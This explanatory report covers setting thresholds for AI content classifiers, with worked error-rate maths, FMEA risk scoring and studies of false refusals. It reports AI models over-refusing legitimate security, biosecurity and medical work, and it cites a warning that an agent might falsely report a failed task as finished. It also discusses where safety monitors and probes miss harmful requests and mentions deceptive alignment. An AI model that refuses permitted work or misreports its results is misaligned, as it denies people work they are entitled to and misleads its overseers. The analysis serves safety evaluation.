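# Choosing the threshold of a content classifier, and how the cost of false refusals limits protection

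## What a content classifier decides, and how a risk analysis counts on it

A content classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful under a written policy. Companies that offer chatbots and other AI systems run classifiers alongside the main model to stop requests for dangerous instructions and answers that contain them. The classifier only produces a score, usually between 0 and 1. The company chooses a threshold, which is the score at or above which the system acts on the text. The classifier and that action together make up a filter.

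In practice, any threshold lets some harmful text through and refuses some harmless requests, and a company that moves the threshold to reduce one kind of error gets more of the other. People who assess the risks of AI systems count filters among the safeguards and rate the risk lower because of them. How much lower they can fairly rate it depends on the threshold, which depends in large part on how many false refusals users will tolerate.

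### From request to answer

A customer of a shop that sells cleaning products might ask its chatbot which ones are dangerous to mix. The question is harmless, but someone who wants to make a toxic gas might ask in similar words.

An input filter scores the question before the main model receives it. *Moderation & Guardrailing*, the documentation for the moderation classifier from the French AI developer Mistral, describes such a filter. The classifier returns a separate score for each of eleven categories, including violence, self-harm, criminal content and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safety rules). If a score crosses the threshold for its category, the main model never receives the request, and the shop's software gets an error message instead of an answer.

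If the question passes, the main model writes an answer, which an output filter can also score. Whether a sentence is alarming can depend on the conversation around it, so Mistral trained its classifier to score the last message in the context of the earlier ones. A Mistral tutorial shows one way to build the output stage. The main model generates three answers to the same question, and the code finds each answer's highest score in any category and keeps the answer whose highest score is lowest. If that score is 0.2 or more, the user gets a stock apology instead.

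A filter's error rates depend on the code around the classifier as well as on the classifier itself. In this design, the user sees a refusal only when all three candidate answers score 0.2 or higher. A developer who asks for five candidates instead of three will therefore see fewer refusals with the same classifier and threshold, but a harmful answer will also have more chances to score below 0.2 and reach the user.

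A high score can trigger actions other than refusal. One is a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the request instead. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 model, and the company's next-most-capable model may still answer most of the requests they block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that some higher-risk requests to Claude Opus 5 fall back to a less capable model, while the safeguards block others outright.

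A filter can also hand doubtful cases to a person. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes refusing immediately when the classifier is confident. When it is not, the paper proposes extra logging and a safety review before the user sees the answer. Moderation API, a vendor of moderation software, helps customers locate the doubtful zone. Once a customer's moderators have resolved a few hundred items, the software compares the scores of allowed and rejected items and suggests thresholds. A filter with a review zone has two thresholds, a lower one for review and a higher one for refusal, and both affect how much harm gets through.

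Sometimes a classifier crashes or takes too long, and returns no score. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a design for a filter that keeps confidential data out of prompts to coding assistants, blocks the prompt after any such error, including a wait of more than ten seconds. The paper's justification is that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only annoys a developer. Mistral lets the deployer choose whether to block requests when the moderation service fails. With that option off, an outage presumably lets every request through, and tests of the classifier's accuracy would not reveal this.

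### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

Each text is either harmful or harmless under the policy, and the filter either acts on it or lets it pass. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop's chatbot receives 100,000 questions, 1,000 of them harmful, and that the filter blocks every question that scores at or above the threshold.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
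|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 (harm caught) | 200 (harm missed) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 (false refusals) | 98,010 (harmless passed) | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,790 | 98,210 | 100,000 |

Four rates follow from the counts:

- The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the filter lets through: 200 / 1,000 = 20%.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches, 800 / 1,000 = 80%, which is always 1 minus the miss rate.
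- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items on which the filter fires: 990 / 99,000 = 1%.
- Precision is the share of blocked items that really were harmful: 800 / 1,790, or about 45%.

So a filter that wrongly refuses only one harmless question in a hundred can still be wrong in more than half of its refusals, because harmless questions are much more common. The base rate, which is the share of traffic that is harmful, is 1% here. If it fell to 0.1%, the same filter would catch 80 harmful questions and refuse 999 harmless ones, and precision would drop to about 7%. The miss rate and the false-positive rate would not change, so people usually describe a filter's setting, called its operating point, by giving these two rates at one threshold on stated data.

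Precision and recall depend on the data used to measure them. Mistral reports precision between 0.8 and 1.0 and recall between 0.7 and 1.0 across its categories, measured on an internal test set. This recall means the classifier missed between 0% and 30% of the harmful items, depending on the category. The documentation does not give the thresholds behind these ranges or the share of harmful items in the test set, so a deployer cannot use the ranges to estimate precision on live traffic.

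False-positive rates vary just as much with the choice of harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters that Anthropic built against jailbreaks, reports false-positive rates on two sets of chemistry questions. The rate was 1.50% on the chemistry part of MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice exam questions. It was 26.05% on the chemistry part of GPQA, whose questions are at graduate level, so the same filter would have wrongly flagged a working chemist's questions far more often than a school pupil's.

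### Deployers set the threshold themselves

A higher score means that harm is more likely, so lowering the threshold blocks more content and raising it blocks less. This can be confusing because a "high threshold" sounds strict. *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails*, a documentation page for the AISIX product, which can apply OpenAI's moderation scores, states that AISIX blocks content when a category's score is at or above the threshold, and that lower thresholds block more aggressively. In Mistral's guardrails, a threshold of 1 turns a category off.

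Mistral supplies default thresholds, which it picked for the best performance on its internal test set. It recommends that deployers with a particular aim, such as fewer false positives, set their own thresholds on the raw scores. In comments in its tutorial code, it likewise tells users to adapt the 0.2 threshold to their use case and safety standards. Deployers' needs differ even within a single category. For example, one of Mistral's categories covers detailed or tailored medical advice, which a clothing shop might reasonably want to keep out of its chatbot but a pharmacy might want to provide.

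Developers set the thresholds as numbers in a program. One of Mistral's examples sets 0.1 for sexual content and 0.3 for jailbreaking. In another, the filter blocks a request because it scored 0.3 for sexual content, above the threshold of 0.1. The same request scored 0.05 for self-harm, below that category's threshold of 0.1. A threshold of 0.4 for sexual content would have let the request through. A developer can set thresholds once for a chatbot, so that they apply to every conversation, and can also override them in a single request.

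Small differences between products can unintentionally remove protection. In AISIX, once a deployer sets a threshold for one category, the software ignores every category without one, even when OpenAI's service flags the text. A deployer who adds a threshold only for violence, intending to be stricter, therefore stops filtering for self-harm. Mistral makes this behaviour a separate setting.

Adjusting the threshold also cannot correct every mistake in the scores. Mistral's documentation includes a sample message with the words "we should start planning how we are going to take over the world", which most readers would take for a joke. The classifier gave it 0.97 for dangerous and criminal content. To let it pass, a deployer would have to raise the threshold so high that the category was almost switched off.

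### The filter as a line in a risk analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, is a method for finding and ranking the ways in which a product or process might fail. ASQ's *FMEA*, a guide from the American Society for Quality, traces it to the US military in the 1940s. A team lists each way of failing (a failure mode) with its causes and effects, and rates how serious the effects are, how often the failure occurs and how easily somebody would detect it. In the common version, which *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* applies to medical software, each rating runs from 1 to 10 and the team multiplies them into a risk priority number:

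risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The detection scale runs backwards from what its name suggests, with 10 for a failure that nothing would catch.

Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a sample entry for deceptive alignment, in which training rewards a model for outputs that trick its human reviewers. The entry lists catastrophic severity, a low but non-zero occurrence and almost no chance of detection. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) includes a table of AI failure modes with typical causes, warning signs and controls for each.

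One line of an FMEA for the shop's chatbot might look like this before and after the team accounts for an output filter. The ratings are invented but use the scales in Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*.

| Failure mode | Control | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives dangerous instructions | None | 9 | 4 | 10 | 360 |
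| Model gives dangerous instructions | Output filter | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 |

A severity of 9 is in the top band, which covers failures that affect safety and breach government regulations. An occurrence of 4 means about one failure in 2,000, where a failure is a dangerous answer. A detection rating of 10 means that no known control would catch the failure, and a 3 means a "high likelihood" that the existing controls will catch it.

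In the second row the filter is a credited control, meaning a safeguard whose stated effectiveness the team uses to lower a rating. Severity stays at 9 because a dangerous answer that gets past the filter does as much damage as it would without one. The whole improvement comes from the detection column. In ASQ's example, a manufacturer that packages tablets treated numbers above 125 as high and took action until all of them were below that. By that standard, the chatbot risk needs urgent action without the filter but no action with it.

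The credit has weaker support than the arithmetic suggests. Mississippi State University's occurrence scale attaches a failure rate to its ratings, but its detection scale has only words, so the team can't use a miss rate to choose between them. If the team had judged the likelihood of detection "moderately high" instead of "high", the rating would have been 4 and the product 144, back above the manufacturer's limit.

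The team could instead credit the filter in the occurrence column, by counting only the dangerous answers that reach a user. With the 20% miss rate from the earlier table, the output filter would reduce these from one in 2,000 to one in 10,000. That rate falls between those for ratings 3 and 4, and the university's instructions are to use the higher rating, so occurrence would stay at 4. With detection still at 10, the line's risk priority number would stay at 360. The same filter therefore either removes more than two thirds of the risk priority number or leaves it unchanged, depending on which column the team records it in. Part of the problem is that the ratings are ranks, and multiplying them treats a 10 as exactly twice as bad as a 5. ASQ also concedes that a lack of data often makes the ratings unreliable.

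The developers of GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, decided to add a filter on the model's answers after failures of this sort. In *Output guardrails* (2024), they report that red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, had exposed problems that the developers did not believe they could fix by rewording the model's instructions.

The shop's FMEA doesn't include the filter's threshold. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use, and the threshold is part of the configuration. The control column lists only "output filter", which could mean a filter that blocks at 0.2 or one that blocks at 0.9, though the second will generally miss more. A developer could switch between them by changing one line of code, and the FMEA would still show a detection rating of 3 and a risk priority number of 108.

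## How the miss rate changes with the threshold

A filter misses more harmful text at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.2, and how much more depends on the classifier's scores. A deployer can measure the difference by running the classifier on texts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

### From scores to a curve

Suppose the cleaning-products shop does this with several thousand past questions and plots the scores. Most harmless questions score low, but some score higher, such as the one about which products are dangerous to mix. Most harmful questions score high, but a few score low because they read like ordinary questions. The two groups' scores overlap, so no threshold separates them completely.

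The threshold is a vertical line through this plot. The false-positive rate is the share of the harmless group on the line or to its right, and the miss rate is the share of the harmful group to its left. Moving the line can't reduce both errors at once, because the filter would also block at 0.3 any question it blocks at 0.5.

The trade-off curve, which engineers usually call the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, shows how the filter performs at every position of the line. To draw it, the shop starts with the line at the far right, where the filter blocks nothing, and moves it left in small steps. At each step, the shop plots the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the bottom left and ends at the top right, where the filter blocks everything. A good classifier's curve climbs steeply near the left edge, while random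 guessing would produce a straight diagonal.

Only the order of the scores affects the curve. Two classifiers that put the same texts in the same order have the same curve, even if one gives most harmful texts 0.9 and the other gives them 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 would be reasonable for the first classifier but would make the second miss most harmful texts.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful texts both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread, and that the average harmful text scores 4 standard deviations above the average harmless one. If we measure scores in standard deviations above the harmless average, the harmless group centres on 0 and the harmful group on 4. Classifiers that report scores between 0 and 1 often squeeze a scale like this into that range, which doesn't change the order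 of the texts or the trade-off between misses and false refusals.

For a threshold t, the two error rates are:

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

miss rate = Φ(t − 4)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations from its average. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the deployer sets the threshold at t = 1.645, since 5% of the harmless group lies above that point. This threshold is 2.355 below the harmful average, so the miss rate is Φ(−2.355), or about 0.9%. The same steps give the other rows.

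| False-positive rate | Threshold t | Distance below the harmful average | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 2.355 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | 2.669 | 1.331 | 9.2% |
| 0.05% | 3.291 | 0.709 | 24% |

All three rows use the same classifier, which misses about 26 times as much harm in the last row as in the first.

Each further cut in false refusals also raises the miss rate by more than the one before. Lowering the false refusal rate from 5% to 0.38% spares 4.62 in every hundred harmless requests and adds about 8 percentage points to the miss rate. Lowering it from 0.38% to 0.05% spares only 0.33 in every hundred and adds almost 15 points. By then the threshold is in the range where many harmful texts score, and very few harmless texts remain above it.

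Services with a lot of traffic have to operate on this steep part of the curve. With 10 million harmless requests a day, a false-positive rate of 5% means 500,000 false refusals, 0.38% means 38,000, and 0.05% means 5,000. How many a company can accept depends on its users and on the harm at stake. For a service of this size, though, the realistic settings probably all lie well below 5%, in a narrow strip at the left edge of the graph, so the classifier's performance on the rest of the curve hardly matters.

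Real scores are not exactly normal, and the difference can be large in the tails. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured a harmfulness score taken from a language model's internal activity. A false-positive rate of 0.1% required a threshold of 3.4 standard deviations, compared with 3.1 for a normal distribution. In the invented example, moving the threshold from 3.1 to 3.4 would raise the miss rate from 18% to 27%. Karne found much higher miss rates. On one set of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, the score missed half at a false-positive rate of 10% and about three quarters at 1%.

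### Why summary scores hide the setting

Published evaluations often describe a classifier with a single number, commonly the area under the trade-off curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The invented classifier has an AUC of about 0.998, which is close to perfect, but it can miss 0.9% or 24% of harmful texts depending on the threshold.

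AUC also gives almost no weight to the part of the curve that matters for a large service. False-positive rates below 0.38% take up 0.38% of the graph's width, so they contribute at most 0.0038 to the area. A classifier that caught nothing in that range could still have an AUC above 0.99.

Shire and Kim (2026) show in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that a classifier's operating point can move a lot while its AUC barely changes. They tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of its text. They set each threshold to flag about 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in a different version of the language model without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in any comparison.

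In the invented example, adding 1.3 to every score leaves the texts in the same order, so AUC stays at 0.998. But if the threshold stays fixed, the filter moves to a different point on its curve without anyone choosing it. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 15%, and the miss rate falls from about 5% to almost zero.

Accuracy and F1 do change with the threshold, but they also change with the share of harmful texts in the test set. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the filter handles correctly. F1 combines precision and recall:

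F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The next table shows both applied to the invented classifier. Two of the columns are for traffic like the shop's, where 1% of texts are harmful, and the last is for a test set where half are.

| False-positive rate | Miss rate | Accuracy, 1% harmful | F1, 1% harmful | F1, half harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 95.0% | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| 0.38% | 9.2% | 99.5% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
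| 0.05% | 24% | 99.7% | 0.84 | 0.86 |

On the shop's traffic, accuracy is highest at the setting that misses the most harm. A filter that blocked nothing would be 99.0% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy of the setting that catches over 99% of harmful questions. F1 ranks the three settings in opposite orders on the two test sets. It is highest at the 5% setting on the half-harmful set and at the 0.05% setting on the shop's traffic. F1 also doesn't account for how much worse a missed harm is than a false refusal, which may be what the deployer cares about most.

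Researchers still rely on F1. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrail models (another name for content classifiers), defines both error rates but describes F1 as "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness". That seems too generous. A high F1 on a benchmark means that some threshold works well on that benchmark's mix of texts, but a deployer can't work out from it how much harmful content the filter would miss at a false-positive rate that users would tolerate.

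### What happens when researchers move the threshold

A threshold sweep, which tests one classifier at many thresholds, shows the trade-off directly. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) ran one in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a larger study of safeguard models in Southeast Asia. Their benchmark has 21,640 prompts and answers in English and seven languages of the region, including Thai, Burmese and Tamil. Some items are translations of existing English tests, which fluent speakers corrected. Others concern local customs and taboos, and native speakers wrote many of those from scratch. Each model's score came from the probabilities it gave to the words "safe" and "unsafe".

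Tasawong and colleagues varied the threshold on three models. Two of them, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had extra training as safety classifiers. Their F1 was highest at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. At the usual threshold of 0.5, these models would pass every harmful text that scored between 0.1 and 0.5. A separate error analysis suggests how much this might matter. In it, LlamaGuard-3 8B, presumably at its default setting, labelled a quarter of the exchanges with a harmful prompt and a harmful answer as entirely safe.

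A deployer shouldn't copy the 0.1, however, because the best threshold for F1 depends on the share of harmful items, which is about half in two of the benchmark's three parts. In the invented example, the best threshold rises from about 2.0 to about 3.1 when the harmful share drops from half to 1%. On live traffic where harm is rare, F1 for these two models would probably peak at a threshold higher than 0.1. The sweep does show that 0.5 isn't a special threshold, and that a team that tests a classifier only at 0.5 may be measuring the effect of the threshold more than the quality of the classifier.

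Unlike the first two models, the third, Gemma-3-it 27B, gave nearly the same results when the threshold moved. It is a general-purpose language model that the researchers asked to classify texts without any extra training. At nearly every setting, it caught most of the harmful texts but also flagged many safe ones.

A likely reason is that its scores bunch up at the extremes. Tasawong and colleagues found that the three models often scored items as clearly safe or clearly harmful even when their human annotators had disagreed about them. If hardly any texts score between 0.1 and 0.9, every threshold in that range gives almost the same result, so the deployer can't reduce false refusals by accepting more misses. Commercial moderation services that return coarse grades have a similar limit. A service that grades texts from 0 to 7 has only seven places to put a threshold between grades.

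A sweep can also show that one threshold works very differently for different kinds of harm. In *Reading, Not Manipulating*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a detector for models that take an image together with a question. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each piece of input passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks. A router scores each sub-network with a number, called a router logit, and uses these scores to pick which ones to use. Before the model starts to answer, the detector applies a simple statistical formula to the router logits to estimate the probability that the request is unsafe.

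Yang and colleagues trained and tested it on HoliSafe, a benchmark that labels the image, the question and the combination separately. A harmless image and a harmless question can be unsafe together. The table gives their results at a threshold of 0.4, which they chose on separate data to keep false refusals low.

| Image | Question | Combination | Outcome counted | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
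| Safe | Safe | Safe | Refused | 5.5% | 12.0% |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Got through | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Got through | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Got through | 14.5% | 13.5% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Got through | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The "got through" figures cover the whole system. The underlying model could still refuse a request that the detector passed, so the detector's own miss rates may be higher.

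When the researchers varied the threshold, most kinds of unsafe request stayed easy to tell apart from safe ones over a range of settings. The exception was an unsafe image with an innocent question. Raising the threshold reduced false refusals but let noticeably more of these requests through. On Qwen3-VL, the miss rate averages about 4% across the four kinds of unsafe request, but a risk analysis that recorded only this average would badly understate the risk from unsafe images.

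Each kind of harm has its own trade-off curve, and a single threshold sets the point on every curve. Suppose one kind of harmful text in the invented example scored an average of 3 standard deviations above harmless text instead of 4. At the threshold with a 0.38% false-positive rate, the filter would miss 37% of that kind, compared with 9.2% of the rest.

The same threshold of 0.4 refused more than twice as many safe requests on Kimi-VL as on Qwen3-VL, which again shows that the threshold alone is a poor guide to the rate of false refusals. Yang and colleagues built a second detector for Qwen3-VL that uses a different set of internal signals. It had an AUC of 0.9887 but still refused 9.5% of safe requests at the operating point they used.

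### Comparing models is a different question

Within one classifier, the trade-off between missed harmful requests and false refusals follows from how a threshold works, so it doesn't need to be shown by experiment. The separate claim that AI models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones could turn out to be false, because it compares systems with different training and trade-off curves.

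*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for the claim about models. The researchers used a language model to write harmful prompts and then rewrite them as harmless prompts that still looked suspicious. Three other models voted on whether each result was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, with a hard subset of about 1,000. The researchers compared how often 32 models refused the hard subset with how often they refused 600 harmful prompts. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models came in the same order on both.

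That figure probably overstates the pattern. The hard subset consists of harmless prompts that several of the largest or newest models had refused, and the paper acknowledges that this selection amplifies the results. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard subset but 73% of the full set. The study also covered only models available at the time, and newer models generally refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors. GPT-4 was an exception to the trade-off. It was much safer than the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the study, but both refused roughly 12% to 13% of the hard subset.

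A newer test did not reproduce the correlation. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models. They compared how often each model refused harmless prompts with how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones, so a trade-off would appear as a negative correlation. The correlation was −0.032, practically zero. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both, refusing 0.80% of harmless prompts and answering 0.16% of toxic ones harmfully. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but answered 29.71% of toxic ones harmfully.

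The result depends heavily on one model, Airavata-7B, which refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones. Without Airavata, the rates that the paper lists for the OR-Bench prompts give a correlation of about −0.4, which is in the same direction as the 2024 finding but much weaker. The harmful-answer rates are also unreliable. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge the answers, and the judges' rates for harmful answers correlated at only 0.356, compared with 0.990 for refusals. Noise that large would partly hide any real pattern.

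*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim on similar evidence, arguing that any attempt to reduce missed harm necessarily makes a system less useful or less convenient. The team works for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, and tested the company's own products alongside others. Their main results give each system one F1 score per dataset and no results at other thresholds.

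Some systems do fit the claim. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored 1.000 on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 0.010 on a set of attacks called SAGE. Those scores could come from a good classifier with a very high threshold or from one that can't recognise these attacks at any threshold, and only testing it across a range of thresholds would show which. Other results in the same tables don't fit the claim. Llama Guard scored higher than the Guardrails AI product on both the harmless look-alikes (0.971 to 0.917) and the SAGE attacks (0.897 to 0.600), so a customer who switched to it would have improved on both, though each check would have taken longer.

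Both papers also include results that come closer to testing a single system. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash longer instructions and had it reason step by step before classifying a prompt. Its score on the SAGE attacks rose from 0.925 to 0.983, but its score on the harmless look-alikes fell from 0.963 to 0.821. When Cui and colleagues instructed models to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more harmful prompts and about 55% more harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20% more harmful prompts and only about 10% more harmless ones. But new instructions can change the order in which a model ranks texts, so they may move it to a different curve as well as along the old one. That might be why Mistral Large's refusals of harmless prompts rose so much less relative to its refusals of harmful ones.

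Training could also explain a pattern across models without involving a threshold. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that models learn to refuse from cues in their safety training examples, and that some of those cues are harmless. A model that has learned them will refuse both harmful and harmless requests. If this is right, better training could reduce false refusals without letting more harm through, which moving a threshold cannot do.

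## What false refusals cost and how they are counted

A company that runs a filter knows how many requests it blocks. But when it wrongly blocks one, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, and much of it never appears in the company's records.

### Who bears the cost

The simplest harm from a false refusal is that the user doesn't get an answer. A shop customer who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and gets an apology still doesn't know which ones to keep apart. The shop's log records a blocked request but not how useful the answer would have been. Some lost answers aren't recorded as blocks, such as when the reply steers the user to a different topic. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, includes such replies in its definition of refusal.

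A refusal partway through a longer job also interrupts the rest of the job. Some biologists use language models to run chains of protein-design programs, and *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) points out that one refusal ends the whole chain. The researcher is delayed, but the deployer sees only a single blocked message that looks like any other. The damage can be worse when nobody is supervising the model. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) warns that an automated security agent might fail at a task but report that it had finished, leaving a system exposed.

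With a fallback, the user gets an answer from a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page warns developers that automated systems may mistake their security work for misuse and reroute their requests to GPT-5.2, though the company expects this to affect very little of its traffic. The deployer can count these switches, but users may not notice them, and those who don't will probably blame the stronger model for the answer they get. When OpenAI wrote a notice quoted in the user forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, it was still planning to add alerts for rerouted users.

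Appeals and human review take the deployer's money and users' time. The deployer pays the reviewers, so it can measure that expense exactly. Users spend time making their case. For example, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* invites security researchers who need a more permissive model to express interest in an invitation-only programme. A small number of appeals doesn't show that false refusals are rare, because only people who think the effort worthwhile will appeal, or complain in public as some users of Claude Fable 5 did in 2026.

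When a filter stops defensive or medical work, some of the people harmed may never have used the AI system. For example, the deployer does not see the customers of a company with a badly secured network. Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 prompts that students typed while defending live computer systems in a US competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, but 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about securing systems against attack.

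These rates are probably too high. In a sample that people also checked, the automatic counter labelled 50% of the answers as refusals, while the majority vote of the human reviewers labelled only 35%. Some of these refusals may also not have been mistakes. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The competition made this legitimate, but a model can't verify that from the text. Mentioning authorisation didn't seem to help, since the models refused 21.8% of the prompts that did so and 11.6% of the others.

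Refusals can also block work meant to prevent the harm that the safeguards target. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which language models screened biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37 of 100 harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 with 18. They refused even more of the stand-ins for toxins (57 and 71 of 100), which a screener most needs to examine. In medicine, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a healthcare robot. The models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

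Most of these figures measure refusals by the models themselves, not by separate filters. The user loses the answer either way, but the rates can't be used to predict how a particular filter would behave.

Finally, some users leave because of false refusals. The deployer loses revenue when they do, so it has a strong commercial reason to care. It can see that a user cancelled an account but usually can't tell whether a refusal was the reason.

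### What users do after a refusal

The best measurement so far of how refusals affect whether users continue covers only the user's next message. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical prompt in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation to estimate the effect of refusals. The study covers 15 models in two public collections of chat logs and gives precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and log sample. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

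Comparing refused users with answered users can greatly exaggerate how much refusals discourage people from continuing, because people who send risky prompts tend to stop early whatever the model replies. With the model Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar prompts.

The effect also depends on who the users are. Refusals by GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and 2.9 points in a sample with extra risky prompts. Users who continue after a refusal may still be dissatisfied. After refusals by GPT-3.5 Turbo in the risky sample, 78% of the non-empty follow-up messages repeated or escalated the refused request.

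These results don't directly measure the cost of a false refusal. Kireyev analysed only prompts that OpenAI's moderation classifier had scored above 0.01, and did not separate mistaken refusals from correct ones. The logs also come from research platforms and mostly from older models. A deployer would learn more by applying the method to its own logs than by using the published figures.

There seems to be no published measurement of how many users close their accounts or move to less guarded tools because of refusals. The nearest figure that Kireyev cites comes from a 2020 study of a banking chatbot, in which a single failure to make progress preceded about 45% of long-term abandonments. Those failures were not safety refusals, and they may not have caused the users to leave. Less guarded tools do exist, though that doesn't show that users move to them. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025)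 reports scores of 57.1 for that open model and 11.34 for GPT-5 on the Hermes developer's own test, where a higher score mostly means fewer refusals.

Experiments on opinions are more common. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. Participants liked refusals least, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones. Adding a reason made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. The refusals were about missing or conflicting information, so people might react differently to a safety block.

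*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 480 people, found that giving general information without the actionable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A deployer that replaces some refusals with such partial answers might annoy fewer people at the same threshold, although a chemist who needed the details still wouldn't have them.

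### Why nearly every block is a mistake

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful exchanges and 9,999,900 harmless ones. The next table applies the invented classifier from the previous section to this traffic, with the same three settings and miss rates.

| False-positive rate | False refusals | Harmful exchanges caught | Precision |
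|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 500,000 | 99 | 0.02% (1 block in 5,000 is correct) |
| 0.38% | about 38,000 | 91 | 0.24% (1 in 420) |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 76 | 1.5% (1 in 67) |

Even at the most lenient setting, more than 98% of the blocks are mistakes, because there are almost 100,000 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. The number of false refusals for each harmful exchange caught is roughly:

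false-positive rate / (recall × base rate)

Better recall can't raise precision much. If the filter caught all 100 harmful exchanges at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, precision would rise only to about 2%. At the recall in the last row, the filter could wrongly refuse only about 1 in 130,000 harmless exchanges if half of its blocks were to be correct.

A filter with such low precision may still be worth running, because one missed harm can be far worse than thousands of false refusals. But the low precision makes human review time-consuming. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each blocked exchange, checking a day's blocks would take about 170 hours at the 0.05% setting and 16,700 hours at the 5% setting.

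When harmful messages are rare, a deployer can use the production refusal rate to estimate false refusals without having anyone read the blocked messages. This rate is the share of all real traffic that the filter blocks, harmful and harmless together. In the last row it is 0.0508%, almost the same as the false-positive rate. The estimate fails where harm is common. In the shop's traffic, where 1% of questions were harmful, the filter blocked 1.79% of all questions but only 1% of the harmless ones.

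### Refusals per message, session, user and topic

A false-positive rate also depends on what the deployer counts. Most rates are per message, but people usually care whether they can finish a conversation or a job. If each message has the same independent chance p of a false refusal, the chance of at least one in a session of n messages is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Rate per message | 10 messages | 50 messages | 200 messages |
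|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 0.38% | 3.7% | 17% | 53% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |

At a false refusal rate of 0.38%, a filter interrupts more than half of sessions with 200 harmless messages. Few people type that many in one sitting, but a coding agent can easily exchange that many with a model during one task. The last column also applies to a single user's messages over time, since someone who sends ten a day reaches 200 in under three weeks.

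In practice false refusals bunch together, because a conversation about pesticides contains far more alarming messages than one about holidays. For the same average rate, bunching means fewer sessions contain a false refusal, but those sessions contain more of them.

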